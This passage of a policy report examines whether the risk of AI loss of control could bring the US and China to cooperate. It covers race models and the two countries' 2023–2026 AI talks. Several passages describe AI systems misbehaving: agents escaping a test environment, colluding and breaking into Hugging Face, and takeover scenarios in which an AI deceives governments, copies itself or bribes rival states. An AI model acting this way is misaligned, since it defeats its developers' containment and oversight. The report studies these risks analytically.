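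In the 1,457 Gallup polls she used, taken between 1953 and 2012, about half of the narrowing in the parties' approval gap had disappeared by the next poll, usually a week or two later. Violent crises may have had a more lasting effect. Polarisation in Congress and approaching elections explained far more of the gap than foreign threats did. The parties briefly came together after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but within two years both of her measures of division had reached new highs.

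In a June 2019 experiment, she attributed half of the reports on China to nonpartisan experts and the other half to the Trump administration, with a picture of the president. A fifth of participants read no report. Republicans and Democrats disagreed least about how threatening China was when they read the experts' version. The gap between the parties was about three times as large among those who read no report, and six times as large among those who read the Trump version. Republicans who read the Trump version became more alarmed, while Democrats did not change their minds.

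Her results come from one unusually polarised country, but the evidence from other countries is not much more encouraging. Bak, Chavez and Rider (2020), in *Domestic Political Consequences of International Rivalry*, compared many states and found that threats from rivals tend to intensify unrest and opposition at home and lead governments to use more repression.

A leader who wants to cooperate with a rival must persuade voters that something else is more dangerous than the country they already fear. That is a harder case to make than the ones Myrick tested. Her results suggest that a president is poorly placed to deliver this warning, because the president's own party may believe it, but a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. Independent experts would probably do better, but they brought the parties closer only on how threatening China was, not on whether to use force against it. Voters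 who agree about a danger may still oppose a deal with the rival to address it.

After a crisis, it helps if a leader acts quickly. The Senate approved the Partial Test Ban Treaty in September 1963, eleven months after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba. A danger that develops slowly gives a leader no such opportunity. A record of hostility to the rival also helps. Opponents could hardly accuse Nixon or Reagan of being soft on communism. Some conservatives attacked Reagan's INF Treaty, but the Senate approved it 93 to 5.

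A state whose rival is divided over a threat has to judge whether the rival's government will still believe in the danger after the next election. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously in 1988, so Soviet officials had good reason to expect that Reagan's successor would keep to it, whichever party won that year. When only one American party accepts a warning, a foreign government has to consider that the other may soon be in power.

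## Whether AI loss of control can act as a common enemy

AI loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. It has not happened, and experts disagree about whether it will. The two countries most able to cause it, the United States and China, are rivals, but several prominent people expect the danger to bring their governments together.

### In the same boat

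The best known of them is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies today's AI. He left Google in 2023 and began warning that AI might take over from people. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton told a conference that May that everyone was in the same boat, so "we all ought to be able to cooperate on trying to stop it." In the same talk, he said competition between countries like the United States and China made the development of such AI inevitable.

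Hinton argued in Shanghai in July 2025 that all countries want to keep AI from taking over, and that any country that found a good way to do so would happily share it (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). He thought governments were unlikely to cooperate on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or fake videos, according to News Sniffer's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*. In an interview that December, summarised by GZERO Media (2025), he proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts towards people. He thought that a discovery of this kind in either country might lead to real cooperation.

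Other supporters of the argument often worry about a different danger. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman developed his version with Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft. *The one danger that should unite the US and China* mentions AI "going rogue itself", but it is more about hackers, terrorists and swindlers using AI, and about trade collapsing because neither country trusts the other's AI-equipped products. Friedman and Mundie want every AI system to contain a "trust adjudicator", a program that would check each action against national laws and common moral principles before allowing it. The program would have to restrain machines cleverer than people, which Friedman concedes may be impossible.

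Friedman returned to the idea in May 2026, just before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. His column, published in the Oman Observer as *US, China have a common foe. It’s not the USSR* (2026), compares the meeting to Nixon's with Mao. The common foe it describes is mainly small groups with powerful AI, such as two men in a cave who use a laptop to attack a country's infrastructure.

*China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) has a similar order of priorities. Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, starts with terrorists, followed by accidental military escalation and market crashes. He imagines a powerful AI system pursuing aims that its makers did not intend only when "looking further ahead". The journalist Robert Wright also thinks the case for cooperation does not depend on an AI takeover. In *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI* (2023),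 he argues that international rules for AI will need intrusive monitoring, which rivals in a cold war won't accept, so the United States should ease tensions first. He treats the shared danger as a reason to end the rivalry, but governments still have to choose to act on it.

Terrorists and criminals are familiar common enemies, and a government can help catch them without giving up its own most advanced AI. Cooperation between the United States and China against hackers would therefore be little evidence of whether they would restrain themselves. Zhao (2026), in *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should align on AI*, complains that both governments assume AI is a tool that will stay under control, and so argue only about who may have it.

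### An enemy that the rivals build

An AI system that escaped control could resemble an enemy more than a virus. Hinton expects AI agents to try to survive and gain control, because both would help them achieve whatever goals people give them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that such a system need not be conscious or hate anyone. It might harm people by using resources they need. But it could respond to what governments did, for instance by deceiving them or copying itself to other computers.

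An enemy that can respond can also divide its opponents. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI system might send its code to foreign governments, ideally ones with little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. This would be a wedge strategy like those Crawford describes. The rival that was behind would have the most reason to accept.

Until a hostile superintelligence exists, meaning a hostile AI far more capable than any human, the United States and China have no enemy to fight. The danger comes from work that their own companies are doing, and it might not look like an enemy until it was too late to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop an AI from becoming a hostile superintelligence but could not stop it afterwards. The British and the Soviets could wait for Germany to attack and still win the war, but on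 this account the United States and China would have to act while the threat was still what Simmel called an abstract enemy.

### Whether both governments see the danger

The argument's first premise, that the danger threatens both states, is the easiest to accept. If a superintelligent system could spread over the internet and overpower the country that built it, the other country would hardly be safe. But a smaller failure might harm only networks in one country.

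Experts disagree about whether loss of control is a real danger. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forty per cent thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophic outcome. These are opinions about machines that don't exist yet. Sullivan notes that some experts expect AI to take decades to spread, while others expect an intelligence explosion within a few years.

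James Fearon, whose account of bargaining between states appears at the start of this report, doubts that the concept of superintelligence is very useful. In a 2025 essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, he asks how anyone can "constructively define something" that people can't currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. Their reply is sound, but it gives a government no estimate of the risk, and defence ministries hear about many other dangers they can't rule out.

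By late 2026, the evidence about loss of control had become more concrete. In February, the International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant abilities, such as working without supervision. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

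The attack showed agents working together against their developer's rules, which researchers had mostly discussed as a possibility. Zhao calls this the behaviour of "an actor, not an instrument". The attack was not AI loss of control in the full sense, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents when it traced the attack to them, about a week after the attack ended.

But people can explain the break-in without believing in superintelligence. An American company failed to contain its own test, and its agents attacked another American company. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that American firms are careless, and an American official could reasonably conclude that OpenAI needs better security. Either conclusion leads to stricter rules at home, without any agreement between the two countries. Other governments also have to rely largely on what OpenAI and its chosen investigators disclose,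 whereas anyone could look at satellite maps of the ozone hole. The incident probably made the danger more believable to people already inclined to worry about it, but it didn't change Trump's mind. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", citing a newspaper report from that September.

Xi Jinping seems to have moved further in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, where he referred to AI "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known use of the phrase about AI in particular. She warns that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and that it isn't clear whether Xi shares foreign researchers' worries. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Chinese leaders used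 to regard the dangers of advanced models as distant because Chinese models lagged behind. She sees a real change in tone but can't tell whether it is strategic or opportunistic. Mundie, who takes part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, says he often finds them far more worried than people in American industry and government.

A Chinese sceptic, Dong (2025), explains why such statements have led to little cooperation. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, written at Tsinghua University, Dong argues that even survival cannot unite humanity because governments and companies compete to define the risk. In Dong's view, American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models makes Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. Dong suggests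 letting different systems of regulation prove themselves in practice rather than seeking a single global agreement.

This explains well why a Chinese official might distrust an American warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. European chemical firms suspected that the ozone scare was an American commercial manoeuvre, but the chemistry behind it was right. Also, countries with competing systems of regulation can learn from each other's mistakes only if those mistakes are small enough to survive.

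### The danger is also the prize

With AI, the rivals are competing to build the very thing that creates the danger. In the nuclear case, both superpowers wanted the weapons, but the danger was a war that neither wanted. In 2024, a commission that advises the American Congress recommended that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to be first to build AI as capable as people. In terms of the five premises, this competition makes it hard for either government to rank the danger above the rivalry.

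Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that AI might escape control and treats this as a reason to race. In a 2024 essay, he argued that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could give up some of it to spend extra time on safety. It could then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. In his view, a country level with its rival could not take that time without falling behind.

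Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead to improve safety, in which the Trump administration has shown little interest. The second objection is more damaging, because a government that has raced for years will have built companies and agencies that want to keep going. Rendall and colleagues also cite Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that a future AI race could revive the thinking behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", with officials accepting a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

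The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a unilateral ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel and colleagues). As evidence, it pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had just announced a plan to develop superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. This is a strong objection to the United States stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to a joint halt that both sides could verify.

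China may not be racing as many Americans assume. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, concludes that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from looser regulation. Washington has also let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China. A government set on winning at any cost would be unlikely to allow that. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the two countries have less to give up than they think. But each acts on what it believes about the other, and if the US races, China could start racing too.

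### Why teams that know the danger still cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much danger competitors would accept in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

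A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and neither knows how capable either of them is. If one lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains x × s × e/μ. But it already had a one-in-two chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses x/2 on average. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(2e). If that figure is above 1, both teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both at 1, each team settles on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Both teams understand this, but neither would do better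 by being more careful alone.

The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the model's formulas. A higher μ means that skill matters more relative to skipping precautions.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 | μ = 2, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% |

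Halving the enmity makes the race safer or leaves it fully safe, whatever the teams know. More information makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Intelligence agencies, or inspectors who report how far each side has got, could therefore do harm. Adding competitors usually increases the danger too. With five teams in the first case, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

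These teams create a threat to all of them, even though they agree exactly how bad it is. Sharing the threat does not make them any less hostile to each other. The danger would be smaller if they were less hostile, which supports Wright's view that rivals should improve relations first.

The result depends on the assumption that the first AI decides everything, so a team that finishes second has lost for good. If a loser could catch up or steal the winner's work, falling behind would matter less and both teams could be more cautious. The model also leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to their rival's victory, and it assumes the teams can't negotiate.

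### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs of people who want to race to build superintelligence imply that racing is a mistake. It assumes that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

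If China believed this, it would have good reason to attack American data centres before the work was finished, or to steal the results. The United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if China did not understand what was happening, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could win. Katzke and Futerman think that China failing to understand would contradict the reason for racing, and that the project is unlikely to stay secret. For China to think it could win, the race would have to be so close that there would be no lead to use for safety work, which is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan.

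If the United States did build an AI system that could defeat any army, the system could also defeat the American army. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for other countries to catch up, and methods of control would be least likely to keep pace with such fast growth. Even if the system obeyed orders, the few people giving them could use it to overthrow their own government.

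Katzke and Futerman therefore assign each state a value of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. They call this a trust dilemma, and it has the same structure as the first game in this report when the common danger is large. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine.

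They also describe a government that would race despite the danger. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It believes that China building one would be as bad as losing control, and sees a 20 per cent chance of that happening if it stops. It will go ahead, but it would stop if inspections could bring the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

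This conclusion holds only if racing alone is worth very little. A leader who is confident of controlling the system, deterring an attack and keeping power at home might value it at 12 instead of 2, which would make the game a Prisoner's Dilemma again. The argument also applies only to governments that believe in superintelligence. A government that considers AI an important but ordinary technology has no reason to sign a treaty against superintelligence, and its companies might build a superintelligence anyway while competing for customers.

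### The leader and the follower

In Katzke and Futerman's game, both states have the same payoffs, although one would normally be ahead. Roussel and colleagues model a leader and a follower, each of which can either race or pause to make its AI safe. If the winner has raced, its AI has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control. A safe win is worth 1, and losing control does the same harm, C, to both states.

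Suppose the winner takes everything and the outcome depends heavily on who is ahead (a setting of 0.1 for the model's uncertainty). By the model's formulas, two evenly matched states both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to, so whether they pause depends on trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Now suppose that the leader would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if both states made the same choice. Once C reaches about 1, the leader will pause even if the follower races, because it would still have a two-in-three chance of winning. The follower won't pause until C reaches about 3.7, because pausing would mean losing its best chance to catch up. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races. Two governments can therefore agree about how bad a loss of control would be and still disagree about whether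 to pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would make a joint pause more likely. They cite warnings from scientists, opinion polls, and the safety institutes and rules that governments created in 2023 and 2024. That trend has not been steady, since Trump revoked one of their examples, Biden's executive order on AI safety, on his first day back in office. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores elections and assumes that both states consider a loss of control equally bad.

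### What acting together would involve

The fourth premise, that joint action works better than acting alone, is fairly secure. A country's own caution does little to protect it if another country loses control of a superintelligence, so the least careful developer may decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 study that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build AI with general abilities. The United States and China could not stop all of these indefinitely, especially if better methods make powerful AI possible on ordinary computers. But a danger from third countries would come partly from outside their own rivalry. They might then cooperate as the United States and the Soviet Union did to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons, a comparison Hinton has made.

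The fifth premise, that neither state expects the other to exploit the cooperation, is more doubtful. Sullivan points out that inspectors can count missiles but can't easily count algorithms or discover everything an algorithm can do. The same model may help with both medical research and weapons. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because with present methods a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. They admit that this would change if developers could spread the work over many sites or do it with far fewer chips. Inspectors who entered the data centres might also learn military secrets, and that risk has often been enough to make governments refuse arms control.

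Sharing research on how to control AI would require less trust. Hinton proposed this in Shanghai, and Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if other forms of cooperation fail. Like a donated dose of smallpox vaccine, a published safety method would remain useful if the other country later stopped cooperating. But generals also want AI that obeys them. A method that prevented a Chinese system from escaping control might also make it a more reliable weapon, so an American government would have to decide whether it feared that weapon more than a loss of control.

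## What the United States and China have agreed on AI dangers

By late November 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to the American side, the two presidents had also agreed that people should take part in any major military decision. These steps require much less trust than a joint pause or inspections of data centres, and both governments kept competing to build the most powerful AI.

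### From Bletchley to Beijing

The two countries first joined a common warning about AI on 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident, and mentioned "unintended issues of control". They promised to identify and study the risks they shared, but accepted that each country might regulate AI differently. The declaration had no legal force and set no limits on AI.

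Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China Daily reported that both sides called it "constructive", but they issued no joint statement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

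Singer (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to the talks to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China seemed to see the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks.

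That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached before they planned new talks in 2026. The Geneva channel ended after Donald Trump returned to office.

Interest revived in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find security flaws experts had missed for decades. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), officials said that alarm in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Someone who had urged Trump's team to continue Biden's dialogue said the team's view had been "far more laissez-faire" until a few weeks earlier.

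The US and Chinese presidents agreed at their Beijing summit to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 19 May (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). He announced no agenda. American media had reported that the leaders would discuss unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons and misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, according to The Wire China, but neither government confirmed this.

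### The September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) list the outcomes. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the fact sheet. Both governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They announced these alongside tariff cuts and the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo.

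The wording commits the two governments to very little. A government can "exchange views" without changing what it does, and agreeing to "establish" a channel does not open one. Neither list sets a deadline for the channel to be working. According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That memorandum might eventually matter more in an accident involving a military AI system, although the list does not connect it with AI.

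The American name for the talks, the Super Intelligence Dialogue, is misleading. Trump wants American documents to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). An "SI incident" can therefore involve an ordinary AI system, and the name doesn't mean that either government has accepted the warnings about machines far more capable than people.

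### What the incident channel still lacks

The governments have not said which events they would report, who would send and receive the reports, or what the reports would contain. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA, the American government broadcaster, that he thinks a likely trigger for a report would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close.

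July's break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has more reason to admit an accident than an attack, so a channel that covers both may mostly carry reports of accidents. Sisson thinks both presidents should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

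A government also can't report an incident it hasn't heard about, so, as Triolo points out, each government would first need rules requiring its country's large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents about a week after the attack ended, so even prompt reporting could have left the government a week behind. Triolo suggests that technical staff run the channel from existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Where the channel is based matters because officials in temporary posts may leave when the government changes.

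A government must also see some benefit in using the channel. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese network. Chinese retaliation would do the United States 50 units of harm, and admitting the accident would do 4, through embarrassment and lost secrets. If China has already noticed the break-in, the chance of retaliation might be 30 per cent if the United States stays silent and 10 per cent if it explains. Explaining then prevents 10 units of harm on average, which is more than the 4 it causes. But if China will probably never notice, the chance might be 5 per cent with silence and 10 per cent with an explanation, so the United States does better to stay silent.

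On these made-up numbers, the channel would mainly carry news of incidents that the other side was likely to discover anyway. That could still prevent a dangerous mistake. A Chinese scholar quoted in AI Safety in China's *China US launch AI dialogue* warns that one country could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. But an attacker could also falsely claim an accident, so the receiving government would want technical evidence, which the sender might not want to reveal. Triolo says whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

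The channel mostly addresses what Arthur Stein, writing about the Cold War, called a common aversion, as the 1963 hotline did. Neither government wants a misunderstood program to start a war, and neither has to stop building AI to send a message. But unlike the hotline, which only had to carry messages between leaders, an AI channel depends on companies noticing and reporting what their own systems have done.

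### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described a more ambitious dialogue on 10 November, a week before Trump left for the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the talks should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. He added that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

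Before the Beijing summit, Singer had proposed talks on testing AI models. He thinks the two countries could discuss, for example, how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. He thinks they should also withhold specialised biological knowledge that could make models more dangerous. These limits would let each side learn from the other without opening its laboratories, but would prevent each from checking the other's results.

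Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, they pledged to cooperate more on AI and drug control, and promised an action plan for what both governments call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. The United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Such an agreement would cover much more than the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released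 after the talks included it.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account was more cautious, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The ministry said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention specific limits on military systems. American officials had not explained what counted as human involvement, such as whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had said how anyone would monitor compliance.

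An understanding of this kind requires more trust than an incident channel does. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A state that secretly let machines decide might therefore win a battle against one that kept its promise. This is closer to the Prisoner's Dilemma behind the test ban, but inspectors would find it harder to verify that a person had made a decision than to detect a nuclear explosion. Liao supports the principle and wants clear limits on which decisions humans must make. He thinks that without them, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

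### Chips, weapons and regulation

The two governments kept competing throughout these talks. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations had been able to rent the use of chips they could not import. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence, but that they had ordered few while trying to develop their own.

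China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. Each government could therefore withhold something the other needed for advanced technology while their officials discussed how to make that technology safer.

Bessent told CNBC that keeping people involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead in the AI race. He also said that attackers were using Chinese models, which he called dangerous, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September, less than a week after Xi's visit, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare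 Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

Trump's position is unclear. He said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. But after Shenzhen, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Judging by these statements, he might accept an agreement between the two governments that costs American companies little, but he is unlikely to accept an international body with power over those companies.

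China is more willing to talk about governing AI, but its government also wants to develop AI quickly. When Guo announced the dialogue in May, he said the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance. Slowing work on the most advanced systems would conflict with the first aim and leave the United States in the lead.

### How the two governments describe the danger

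The two governments use similar words for parts of their agreement, but their accounts differ in ways that matter.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | AI, with no change of name listed |
| The dialogue | Exchange of views on SI risks and benefits | Exchange of views on AI risks and benefits |
| The channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
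| Military decisions | People always involved, and no major action by SI alone | AI under human control, with no specific military limits |

Chinese leaders describe the danger mainly as a loss of human control. ABC Color's *China y EEUU alcanzan acuerdo sobre carbón y establecen canal de diálogo* (2026) reports that during the September visit Xi called for AI to remain under human control and benefit people, while Trump wrote on social media that the technology should be left as it is. Xi's phrase could cover an AI system that escapes its developers, but Rebecca Arcesati warned about his July speech that "control" can also mean political control. American and Chinese officials who agree to the same words may therefore mean different things by them.

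American officials talk more about particular attackers. Earlier in 2026 Bessent said he expected a "protocol" to keep advanced models from hackers and criminal groups, according to Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*. The administration also worries about agents that act without permission, if the reports about the May agenda are right. Yet in June Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was that China, its partner in the dialogue, would get ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

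Experts in the two countries may agree more about AI dangers than their governments do. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's. Singer concludes that both sides now take extreme risks seriously, which was not the case in Geneva. This is good evidence of what researchers think, but weaker evidence of how Xi or Trump would rank the risks against losing the AI race.

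Agreeing on terms could therefore be a useful task for the dialogue. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Triolo expected officials at the September talks to try to settle basic questions, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). The Chinese scholar in *AI Safety in China* also proposes a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks. But the definitions would also determine which companies a future rule covers, so each government has a reason to argue for its own.

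### Limited cooperation so far

Once the incident channel works, it will be a case of limited cooperation, because it addresses a single danger and leaves the rivalry in place. So far, the two governments have mostly agreed to cooperate later. A protocol against hackers could become a small alignment against a third party, but the September lists do not include one. Nothing in the record resembles rivalry termination. Taiwan is still in dispute, and according to ABC Color, Trump was withholding a weapons package for the island as a bargaining chip with Beijing.

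The common threat partly explains this. Officials in an administration that had shown little interest in AI talks began exploring an emergency channel soon after Mythos appeared, before they had any agreement to justify. A channel for incidents also fits the danger they named. But the alarm over Mythos was about hacking, which can happen without an AI system escaping control, and the account of Beijing's alarm comes from an American newspaper.

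Trade explains much of the timing. The governments announced the AI dialogue together with coal purchases and a reciprocal tariff cut covering $30 billion of goods in each direction. Just before Xi arrived, they had extended their tariff truce until January. Bessent led the American side of the AI talks and also handled trade. For both governments, opening another channel was an easy way to make the truce look more durable.

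The rapport between Trump and Xi also helped, though Biden and Xi had agreed on AI talks in 2023 without any such friendship. Bessent said on 10 November that the relationship between the presidents now defined relations between the countries (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). In Shenzhen, Xi greeted Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for any foreign leader (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)). But Jon Czin, a former CIA analyst, argues in ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* that Xi is unsentimental about personal relationships and uses these meetings to assess the other side.

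Each government also wants to influence the rules. The United States got its preferred name for the technology, at least in its own documents. Guo described the two countries as the leading AI powers, and holding talks as equals supports that description. In 2024 China hoped to use the talks to oppose American export controls. Singer says the United States should again refuse to trade chips for promises about safety.

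Biden's talks lapsed while AI was becoming more capable, so a growing danger was not enough to keep the governments talking. On balance, the threat best explains why they chose an incident channel, while the truce and the presidents' wish for successful summits better explain why they agreed to it in September. The channel is therefore vulnerable, because China could suspend AI talks over an unrelated dispute, as it did with climate talks.

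Some analysts doubt that the two countries can agree on much more. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the limit. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The leader-and-follower model of Roussel and colleagues partly supports this view, since the follower in the model has the most to lose by pausing. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University also expects no substantive change from summits, because he thinks the United States has chosen strategic competition.

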